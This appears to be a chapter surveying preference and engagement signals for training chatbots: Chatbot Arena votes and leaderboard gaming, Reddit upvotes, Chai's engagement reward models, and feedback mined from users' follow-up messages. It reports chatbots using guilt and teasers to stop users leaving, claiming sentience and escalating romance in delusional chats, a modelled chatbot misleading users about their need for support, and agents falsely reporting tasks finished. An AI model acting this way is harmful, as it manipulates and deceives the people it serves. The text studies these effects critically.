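Two large datasets come from people who vote for free and without guidelines. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) uses upvotes on Reddit.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how Chatbot Arena works. A visitor types a prompt and sees replies from two models, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so visitors can't simply favour a well-known brand.

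A vote for A makes A's reply the chosen one and B's the rejected one. The other two buttons produce no preference pair, though a developer could treat "both are bad" as a thumbs-down for each reply and train on those with KTO. If the visitor continues the conversation, each model answers in its own thread, so later votes compare two conversations with different histories, and only votes on the first replies give a strict preference pair.

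Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported 240,000 votes and found that visitors agreed well with expert raters. By June 2026, Arena (2026) counted more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users.

### Reddit upvotes and comment timing

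Each example in SHP has a Reddit post that asks a question and two comments that answer it. People wrote all the comments, and the label reflects the votes of many readers, mostly people other than the one who asked. The dataset has about 385,000 pairs from 18 forums, on subjects from baking to legal advice.

A Reddit comment's score is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. Early comments tend to score higher because more people see them, so the researchers at Stanford kept a pair of comments only if the later one had the higher score. For example, if one cook answers at 9:00 and gets 40 points, and another answers at 11:00 and gets 90, the second answer becomes the chosen reply. If the 9:00 answer had the 90 points instead, its head start might explain the result, so the researchers would leave the pair out.

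This rule reduces the advantage of being seen first, but it also means the chosen comment is always the later one. A model could therefore learn to favour whatever is typical of late comments, such as correcting or adding to what others have written.

The rule also can't undo herding. Reddit users see a comment's current score before they vote, and a high score attracts more upvotes. The Stanford researchers caution that independent votes might have produced different labels, and that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one.

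A reward model with 3 billion parameters, trained on these pairs, predicted the preferred comment in 72% to 73% of new pairs. Accuracy ranged from 65% to 80% between forums, and the researchers warn that a model trained on cooking questions will do poorly on questions about cars. They got better results on most cooking pairs by training on less data. They kept only pairs in which one comment had at least twice the other's score, because a narrow lead in upvotes indicates a weak preference. They also used at most five pairs per post, since a post with 50 comments could otherwise supply up to 1,225. Stanford NLP's successor dataset, *SHP-2*, adds answers from Stack Exchange and has over a million examples.

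### How Arena computes its scores

Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, but assigns the hidden score s to each model instead of each reply. It chooses the scores that best fit all the votes. This is fairer than counting wins, because a model gets more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. It also lets Arena rank two models that have never been compared directly. Arena then converts the scores to a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes, and a 10-point lead just over 51%.

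In August 2024, the operators tried to find out how much of a model's score came from the look of its replies. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, known as style control. It adds four terms to the formula, for differences in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists:

P(A wins) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)

Each z measures how far the two replies differ in one feature, and each g is a weight estimated from the votes at the same time as the models' scores. For length, z starts from the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens is therefore 0.02 for replies of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for replies of 40 and 20 tokens. If long replies tend to win whichever model wrote them, the length term accounts for those wins, and a model that wins mainly by writing at length gets a lower score.

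Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When length was left out of the formula, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long replies tend to have more lists.

GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, had ranked 6th, above much larger models. With style control, it fell to 11th. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first.

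These corrections are approximate. As LMSYS acknowledged, a worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, so controlling for length may remove credit the model deserves. Style control also adjusts only for the four features, so any appeal they don't measure still affects the scores.

Tone is one example. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a language model classified replies by tone, and very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except "negative". Even very negative replies beat them 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. These figures are also observational, and the very positive replies may have been better in other ways.

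### Meta's experimental Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the announcement, as quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, gave an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of the Maverick model. That score put it in second place, but the version that developers could download was a different one.

After complaints, Arena published over 2,000 battles involving the experimental version. Its replies were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena said Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then tested the standard version, which ranked 32nd.

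Meta had labelled the model as experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Mark Zuckerberg later confirmed the reason for the gap, saying in a podcast quoted by Willison (2025) that the released model "has no tuning for that at all, so it's further down".

Style control lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth, so length and formatting explain little of the gap between the two versions. Tone and emojis, better content, or both may explain the rest. Arena's sentiment analysis also moved the experimental version down, which suggests that tone contributed. The Decoder points out that many models had almost the same score, so a fall of 30 places exaggerates the gap in scores.

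An Arena vote has advantages over an engagement measure such as time spent chatting, because the voter has seen an alternative and deliberately gives an opinion. But voters judge replies by reading them, often without checking the facts, and a developer can win votes with more attractive replies just as it can keep users chatting with more entertaining ones. Arena votes also show the biases toward length and agreement seen in some paid raters' choices.

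People who vote for a cheerful reply may sincerely enjoy it, and in casual conversation that could be what they came for. But it is a mistake to treat the score as a measure of accuracy or usefulness, particularly after a developer has tuned a model to raise it.

### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. They analysed data on 2 million battles and 243 models. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

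The best-known finding of "The Leaderboard Illusion" is that Meta tested 27 private variants on the main Arena before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on the image leaderboard. Google tested 10. A company could test many variants under anonymous labels and publish only the score of the one it released.

When a company picks the best of many scores, part of the gain can come from luck. Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different labels, and it scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that this difference was well within the noise, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But with margins of that size, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high on average.

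The other is that voters may really prefer some variants to others. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, each better on some internal tests, and these scored 1097 and 1059. Nine models ranked between them, though the margins of error again overlapped.

The two sides disagreed about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that such figures depend on how much the simulated models vary, and that the researchers had chosen this variation arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said this gain would disappear as new votes came in.

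New votes correct for luck, but a variant that voters really do prefer keeps its advantage. LMArena considers this a good thing because the site is helping developers find their best models. That is true if the votes measure what makes a model good. But if voters partly reward cheerfulness or length, a company that tests 27 variants and releases the winner has optimised for those qualities, even if it never trains on the votes.

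There was also a dispute about whether the practice was secret. LMSYS (2024) had published a policy in March 2024 that allowed anonymous tests of unreleased models, with private results, and let developers receive samples of up to 20% of the votes. But LMArena promised in its reply to state explicitly in future that developers could test several variants, so the earlier policy had not been clear on this point.

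### Training on Arena data

Every battle also gives the developers of the two models a prompt from a real user. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the Arena. Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, so their total for all open models is 38.6%, which is closer to LMArena's figure.

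Chatbot Arena prompts from one month help developers prepare models for the next. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Arena prompts are also an unusual sample of what people ask. A released set of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

To see how much Arena data could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. Each copy got the same amount of training, but with a different share of examples from Arena battles. They tested the copies on Arena Hard, which uses prompts from Arena visitors. GPT-4o compared each reply with one from a Llama model of similar size. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

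| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, giving the paper's widely quoted 112% gain. LMArena replied that no human had voted in this test, so it did not show a gain on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had relied on earlier evidence that Arena Hard ranks models almost exactly as Arena voters do. That evidence came from models in general, and the match may be weaker for a model trained specifically on Arena examples.

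They interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test and would miss an improvement in answering open questions, so some of the gain may be useful outside the Arena. The experiment used ordinary fine-tuning on example answers rather than DPO on votes, so it shows the value of having the right prompts and replies more than the effect of the preferences.

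### Changes to the Arena since 2025

Arena adopted some of the critics' proposals. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records new limits on repeated prompts, which removed about 10% of votes, and a filter for people whose votes look arbitrary. Since September 2025, the site has marked scores from anonymous pre-release testing as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. The site also publishes a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while the official list included only 47.

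The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026, updated in April) also cover the problem with Maverick. A developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it has been retested.

Style control had become the default view of the text leaderboard by October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. New biases still turn up. In March 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into battles partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these battles favoured the reply on the left, and that models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.

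Arena has also begun to rely less on votes. Its leaderboard for agents, launched in June 2026, uses records of behaviour such as file downloads and retries. In October, Arena added an "Alignment Index", which measures how often agents do three things that a voter who reads only the final answer could easily miss: take unauthorised actions, attribute things to the wrong source and falsely report that a task is finished.

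Arena did not meet the critics' main demand, which was to publish every score. Developers can still test several private variants, receive conversation data from those tests and withdraw a model before its score is final. They also pay Arena for more detailed results, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this evaluation service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

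## Conversation length and retention: Chai's companion chatbots

A company that runs a chatbot can learn from what its users do, without asking them for deliberate judgments like the votes on Chatbot Arena and Reddit. Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, published the first detailed account of training a reward model on records of user behavior. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, wanted replies that would keep people talking and bring them back to the app. They thought paid raters would be slow and expensive, and would struggle to judge how engaging a reply was.

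### Three automatic labels

The reward model needed examples of replies marked good or bad. The researchers took the marks from three things that users already did in the app:

- Continuation: a reply is good if the user keeps writing after it, and bad if the conversation ends there.
- No retry: a reply is bad if the user presses the button that asks for a new one, and good otherwise.
- Star rating: the app asks for a rating of one to four stars on about 5% of replies, and a reply is good if it gets at least a chosen number of stars.

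The continuation label counts a reply as good if the user sends at least K more messages after it. In a conversation with ten replies, K = 2 marks the ninth and tenth as bad. Irvine and colleagues tried K values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and found that 2 worked best. They give the size of the improvement only as "X%", one of several unfilled placeholders in the paper.

These labels are crude. The last reply before a user leaves for dinner counts as bad, and a dull reply early in a long conversation counts as good. But the labels cost nothing and are plentiful. Chai's dataset has 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot, so a conversation with ten replies appears ten times. Each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a tenfold increase in the size of the reward model added only 5.

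### Best-of-N selection

The chatbot was a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels and other literature because ordinary dialogue data had made its replies bland. Each time the user sent a message, GPT-J generated four possible replies. The reward model, a much smaller model based on GPT-2, took the recent conversation and each reply as input and estimated the probability that the reply would earn a good mark. The user saw only the reply with the highest score. This method is called best-of-N selection, here with N = 4, and it leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged.

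Selecting from four candidates can make a reply at most four times as likely as it was before, whereas DPO can multiply the odds of one reply over another by thousands. If GPT-J almost never wrote a certain kind of reply, the reward model could not make it common. Using more candidates strengthens the effect. Conversations were 6.9% longer with eight candidates than with four, and 13.6% longer with sixteen. But doubling the number of candidates also doubles the cost of running the chatbot, and slower replies shorten conversations, by 3% when the researchers added a one-second delay.

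The reward model may score replies higher because they appear in conversations that would have gone well anyway. Best-of-N also makes this error less harmful, because all four candidates answer the same message, and an increase in score that they share doesn't affect which one is selected.

Irvine and colleagues described selection as a first step. They planned to train the chatbot and the reward model in turn on new conversations, which would have removed the fourfold limit.

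### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai ran A/B tests of its chatbot with and without a reward model. Most lasted about twelve hours and measured the average number of messages a user sent per conversation. The largest increase, according to the paper's abstract, was 70%. With 12 million training examples each, the reward model trained on the continuation label lengthened conversations by 51%, and the one trained on the no-retry label by 21%.

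Reward models based on star ratings were less effective. Those that predicted ratings of at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9% to 10%, but one that predicted the full four stars had no clear effect. The researchers concluded that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding the best ones.

They also ran a longer test, in which they split new users into four groups: one for each of two labels, one for a combination of the two, and one with no reward model. After thirty days they compared how many users in each group were still using the app. The table gives changes relative to the group with no reward model.

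| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The retention figures are relative increases too. If 10% of users would have stayed without a reward model, a 30.3% increase means about 13% stayed with one.

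According to the abstract, the 70% increase in conversation length "translates to" the increase of more than 30% in retention, but the monthly test does not support this. The combined label had the best retention but lengthened conversations by only 17%. The no-retry label hardly lengthened them, yet its effect on retention was twice that of the continuation label. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the combined label's lead over the no-retry label could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the continuation label's smaller effect.

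The reason the no-retry label did so well is unclear. Requests for a new reply fell by about the same amount in all three groups, so its success doesn't seem to come from users getting fewer replies that annoyed them.

### The argument that people return to what they enjoy

Irvine and colleagues argue that a social chatbot's purpose is to entertain. People who find its replies captivating will talk for longer and be more likely to come back, so conversation length and retention measure how well it entertains them. They also consider these measures more objective than asking people for ratings.

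Retention is some evidence of enjoyment, because nobody has to use a companion app and a month is long enough for some of the novelty to wear off. The no-retry result also fits this argument, since a user who asks for a new reply was presumably unhappy with the old one, and training against such replies brought more people back. But the study assumes that engagement reflects enjoyment and does not show it. The star ratings were its most direct measure of users' opinions, and choosing replies likely to get the top rating did not clearly lengthen conversations.

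*Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a follow-up paper from Chai, acknowledges that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest". It adds another engagement measure, the average time spent per visiting user. It also tracks the share of a group who are using the app at each time t after the start and fits the curve αt^γ to it. α gives the initial level of use and γ determines how quickly it fades, but neither measures whether users enjoy themselves. A new chatbot does better on this measure if people use it more at first or if their use fades more slowly.

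### Manipulative farewells

The continuation label can reward a chatbot for keeping a user who is trying to say goodbye. If a user writes "I'm off to bed" and the chatbot answers "Sleep well!", the conversation ends and the reply counts as bad. If the chatbot answers "Wait, don't you want to hear my secret?" and the user writes back, the reply counts as good.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion apps do when users say goodbye and how users respond. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. In three sets of conversations, 12% to 23% contained a farewell, and the share could exceed half among the longest conversations.

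They then audited six popular apps. On each app, GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations, saying goodbye after four exchanges. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss or ignoring the goodbye. The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced none.

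The audit cannot show what caused this behaviour. Training on engagement may have, but the researchers talked to popular characters on three of the apps, and some of those characters may be clingy by design. Chai, the company known to have selected replies for engagement, had the lowest rate of the five.

De Freitas and colleagues tested the tactics in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a companion based on GPT-4, then had to send a farewell. The chatbot answered with one of six messages, chosen at random: a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies modelled on those in the audit. The participant could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

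All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the polite goodbye, after which participants stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. The most effective reply was a teaser, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", after which they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The paper reports an increase of up to 14 times, which is large mainly because so few people wrote anything after an ordinary goodbye. Participants stayed for 63 seconds after a reply in which the chatbot grabbed the user by the arm, and for 42 seconds after one that begged them not to leave.

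The teaser lengthened conversations without making people expect to enjoy them more. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the researchers compared the teaser with the polite goodbye and asked participants how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. After a 15-minute chat, expected enjoyment averaged 57 on a scale of 0 to 100 with the teaser and 58 without it, while curiosity averaged 68 with the teaser and 52 without it. The results were similar after a 5-minute chat.

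Many people who kept writing were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations from the first experiment, all of which included a participant's answer to a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the participant repeated that they were going. Some were being polite. Others were angry, and anger was associated with sending more messages but not with staying longer.

The random assignment makes this good evidence that the replies caused people to stay. The explanations are less certain, because the researchers inferred the role of curiosity and anger from how participants' answers related to their behaviour, rather than by randomly assigning people to feel them.

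These experiments undermine conversation length as a measure of enjoyment, but they lasted minutes and are weaker evidence about retention. People who feel manipulated might not return, in which case a company that measured retention would learn to avoid such tactics. De Freitas and colleagues tested part of this idea by showing another 1,137 people one of the farewells from an imaginary app and asking whether they would consider giving up the app. On a 100-point scale, intention to leave was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the chatbot grabbed the user's arm, 70 after it begged and 43 after the teaser. The app was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that measuring retention would discourage crude manipulation but not the teaser, which worked best.

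### Romantic messages in delusional conversations

Longer use can also accompany serious harm. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking, such as the belief that the chatbot was conscious or that the user had discovered faster-than-light travel. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, rather than companion apps.

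A language model labelled each message for 28 features, such as romantic interest or the chatbot claiming to be sentient. In a sample, its labels matched the majority view of human annotators 78% of the time. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much longer a conversation continued after a message with a given feature than after one without it, controlling for the message's position in the conversation.

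The rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after a message of romantic interest from either the user or the chatbot, and more than 50% longer after a message in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These two kinds of message often occurred together. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

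This finding is a correlation, unlike the results of Chai's A/B tests or the farewell experiments. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that romantic messages may have kept people talking, or that people may have become romantic in conversations that were going to be long anyway. Their participants also came forward because they had been harmed, so the study cannot show how common such conversations are or whether romance is associated with longer conversations among other users.

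A reward model trained on the continuation label may learn to score romantic replies highly if they tend to come before long conversations, even if they do not cause people to stay. A label based on continued use would also have marked most of the chatbot's replies in these logs as good.

### Coming back without being better off

People can return to a chatbot because they have no better option. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, and followed some of them for several months. Participants valued having someone to talk to who was always available and did not judge them. They also described becoming dependent and having only their own side of a story confirmed, and many continued despite knowing the risks. Some could not afford therapy, and one said they wished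 they had a person to talk to instead.

Such interviews cannot show how often people return because they lack alternatives, and some of these people may have been better off with a chatbot than with nothing. But anyone using retention to measure satisfaction would count them all as satisfied.

Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026), in *Sweet Little Lies*, use a simple mathematical model to examine how a chatbot could raise engagement by misleading people about their need for support. The user thinks there is a probability p that they need support, and will talk to the chatbot only if that probability reaches a threshold x. The chatbot knows the truth. It always tells people who need support that they do, but it also tells some of the others the same thing. Users know how often this happens, so if there are too many false alarms, they stop responding. The highest rate of false alarms that still works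 is

p(1 − x) / ((1 − p)x)

With p = 0.3 and x = 0.5, this comes to 43%. The chatbot then engages the 30% of people who need support and 43% of the remaining 70%, or 60% altogether.

In the model, a user gains 1 − x from talking when they need support, x from not talking when they don't, and nothing otherwise. With the misleading chatbot, the average gain is 0.35, the same as with no chatbot. Pahuja and colleagues conclude that deception can increase engagement without making users worse off. A better comparison is an honest chatbot, which would engage only the 30% who need support but raise the average gain to 0.5. In this example, misleading users doubles engagement but removes all of the chatbot's benefit to them.

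The model shows that engagement and benefit can move in opposite directions even when users respond rationally. Pahuja and colleagues also find less room for deception when people have a good sense of their own emotional state. The model assumes that users know exactly how often they are misled, and it is not evidence about real products.

### Laws on designing for engagement

China's rules on human-like AI, in force since 15 July 2026, limit engagement as a design goal, while California's law on companion chatbots does not. The Chinese rules cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction. According to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they forbid providers to please users excessively in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships. Providers may not make addiction, or the replacement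 of human contact, a goal of the service. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and may not obstruct them by continuing the interaction. For users known to be minors, California's SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. According to a California Assembly committee's summary, an earlier draft would have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement", but the enacted text leaves this out.

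## Signals read from what users do and write next

Chai's continuation label records only whether a user keeps writing, not what they write. Suppose a chatbot gives a student the wrong solution to an equation. The student might answer "That's not right", point out the mistake, or ask the same question again. After a good solution, the student might write "Thanks!" or go straight to the next problem. A developer can turn such messages into labels for the chatbot's previous reply without asking anyone for a rating.

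### BlenderBot: length and mood

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, compared several of these labels on one chatbot. Their data contained 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot for casual conversation, and the messages that users wrote back. They tried four kinds of label:

- Any answer: a reply is good if the user writes back at all.
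- Length: a reply is good if the user's next message has at least 20 words (or at least 5, in another version).
- Sentiment: a reply is good if the next message has at least five words and a language model classifies it as positive (or as positive or neutral, in another version).
- Joy: a reply is good if the next message has at least five words and a model that recognises emotions classifies it as joyful.

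For each label, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether a reply would count as good, and used it to pick the highest-scoring of 20 candidates. Five crowdworkers compared each selected reply with BlenderBot's ordinary one. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to check the replies for unwanted behaviour, and its answers matched their own more than 90% of the time.

In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

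| Label | Lead over ordinary replies | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asks for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17% | 9% | 32.5% |
| Any answer | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% | 46% |
| At least 5 words | +5 | 19% | 9.5% | 56% |
| Positive or neutral | +8.5 | 13% | 6% | 60% |
| Positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% | 41% |
| Joy | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% | 49% |

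Only the 20-word label and the joy label improved the ratings by a statistically significant amount at the 5% level. Selecting for any answer did not improve the ratings, and it produced the most controversial replies, possibly because provoking people is a good way to get a response. The 20-word label improved the ratings most but also produced more unfriendly replies than ordinary BlenderBot, as users can also write long messages to berate the chatbot.

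The percentages come in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 replies per label. With samples of that size, it is unlikely to be chance that controversial replies fell by half with the joy label, but the rise in unfriendly replies from 9% to 12.5% is a difference of only seven replies.

Rewarding cheerful answers also has a drawback. Pang and colleagues warn that avoiding controversy could prevent serious conversations, such as those about injustice or a user's bad day. They also tried longer-term labels, such as the total number of words in the user's later messages, but could not train a classifier to predict them well.

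### What people write back to ChatGPT

Later researchers studied requests for help, where users often say in a follow-up message what was wrong with the reply. Many used WildChat, a set of over a million ChatGPT conversations from people who shared their logs in exchange for free access.

Estimates of how often these messages contain feedback vary widely. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify users' messages and found that about 36% of those after the opening request refined that request or commented on the reply. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used another model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages and found negative feedback in 17%. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages.

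Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as feedback. "Could you label the y-axis?" might be a complaint about a chart or the next step in making one. The studies agree that praise is rare, making up between 1% and 2% of follow-up messages in the two larger samples. Most satisfied users move on without comment, so silence is hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with clicks and copies: a user who doesn't copy a reply has not necessarily rejected it, and some kinds of reply are more likely to attract reactions than others.

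Language models also make mistakes when identifying feedback. In the conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Peng and colleagues used a stronger model and found that most of its positive and negative labels were correct.

A real complaint may still be a poor guide to other conversations. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A language model judged that 48% of the critical feedback in their sample of real chats would apply to everyone who asked the same question.

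### Praise for harmful answers, complaints about refusals

Users sometimes praise a chatbot for doing something it should have refused to do. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, both in WildChat and in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of chats from the Chatbot Arena website. Many of the praised replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M came from attempts to get around a model's safety training, in which the user encouraged the model to continue. In WildChat, by contrast, the requests that led to praise were the best written on average, so praise there may more often reflect good replies.

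Complaints about justified refusals cause good replies to be labelled as bad. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on 186,000 WildChat replies, each labelled with one of four levels of satisfaction, from outright rejection to explicit thanks. They left out messages with no clear feedback, but counted a relevant follow-up question as mildly positive. They also used a language model to find complaints about correct refusals, and changed the labels in those cases. There were 572, about 0.3% of the data.

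With these corrections, a 4-billion-parameter version of the reward model preferred a correct refusal to a harmful answer 90.4% of the time, up from 28.5% without them. But on harmless requests, it preferred a helpful answer to a refusal 72% of the time, down from 97%.

The users' reactions were useful in other respects. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong reply has the more attractive style, the 8-billion-parameter version chose correctly 69.7% of the time, while eight conventional reward models scored between 42% and 63%. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong, which would be an advantage over raters who never try to use the answer. But on RewardBench, their model scored 86%, lower than most of the conventional ones.

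They then used it to train a Llama model with DPO, pairing the best and worst of eight new replies to each prompt. The model's score on Arena Hard rose from 55.7 to 63.5 when it wrote the replies during training, but did not improve when the replies came from a fixed set written beforehand.

### Does the content of a complaint help?

Reducing a user's complaint to a label of "bad" discards most of what the user wrote. Liu and colleagues tested whether the discarded text was useful by having GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints. It wrote one version from the request alone and another after seeing the original reply and the complaint. The researchers then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set of new answers.

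Training on answers that took complaints from WildChat into account raised scores on MT-Bench but lowered them on WildBench. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, Vicuna scored 6.86 after this training and 6.38 after training on answers that did not take the complaints into account. Mistral scored 6.32 and 5.77. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, using the complaints lowered Vicuna's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral's from 51.7 to 31.8. Training with KTO on good and bad labels alone helped Mistral but made Vicuna slightly worse on WildBench.

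One explanation is that WildBench users say exactly what they want. A model trained on complaints learns to guess what users want but don't ask for, such as labels on a chart. This helps with vague requests but can make the model depart from precise instructions.

Another explanation, from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, is that AI judges fail to notice the improvements. They had a language model plant errors, such as a reversed condition in a program, in good answers to 500 difficult requests. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with and without a comment explaining the error. The comment raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for a strong model, Gemini 3 Flash, and from 43% to 78% for a small one, Qwen3-8B.

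The researchers then selected the cases where Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the error only when given the comment. A stronger Gemini model, acting as judge, preferred the corrected answer in 55% of them. In the rest, it called a tie or preferred the answer that still had the error. With Qwen3-8B's answers, the judge preferred the corrected one 81% of the time, presumably because a strong model can more easily spot the errors that a small model can't fix unaided.

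This is good evidence that automatic judges can undervalue feedback. The researchers report similar results for complaints in real chats, but in those chats their automatic check of whether an answer fixed the problem agreed poorly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for the planted errors). They also tested revised answers without training a model on them, so a biased judge may explain only part of the drop on WildBench.

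### DPO pairs from follow-up messages

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built preference pairs from messages in which users asked for a change or pointed out a problem. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters rewrote its earlier reply to take the message into account. The rewrite became the chosen reply and the original the rejected one. If a user asks about exercise and then writes "Can you add some numbers?", the version with statistics is the chosen reply. The pair also includes a short profile of the user, which a language model wrote from earlier conversations, so that DPO can train the model to favor statistics for this user without favoring them for everyone.

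To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers replaced all its replies in the logs with replies written by Llama. They therefore used complaints about ChatGPT's replies to reject Llama replies that the users had never seen.

Many requests have no useful follow-up. Llama wrote 64 replies to each of these, and an existing reward model scored them using the user's profile. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies became a pair. The table compares both methods with versions that leave out user information. The WildChat column shows how often OpenAI's o3 judged each model's reply better than ChatGPT's original. The AlpacaEval column gives length-adjusted win rates.

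| Training | WildChat requests | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| New answers written without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites based on the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
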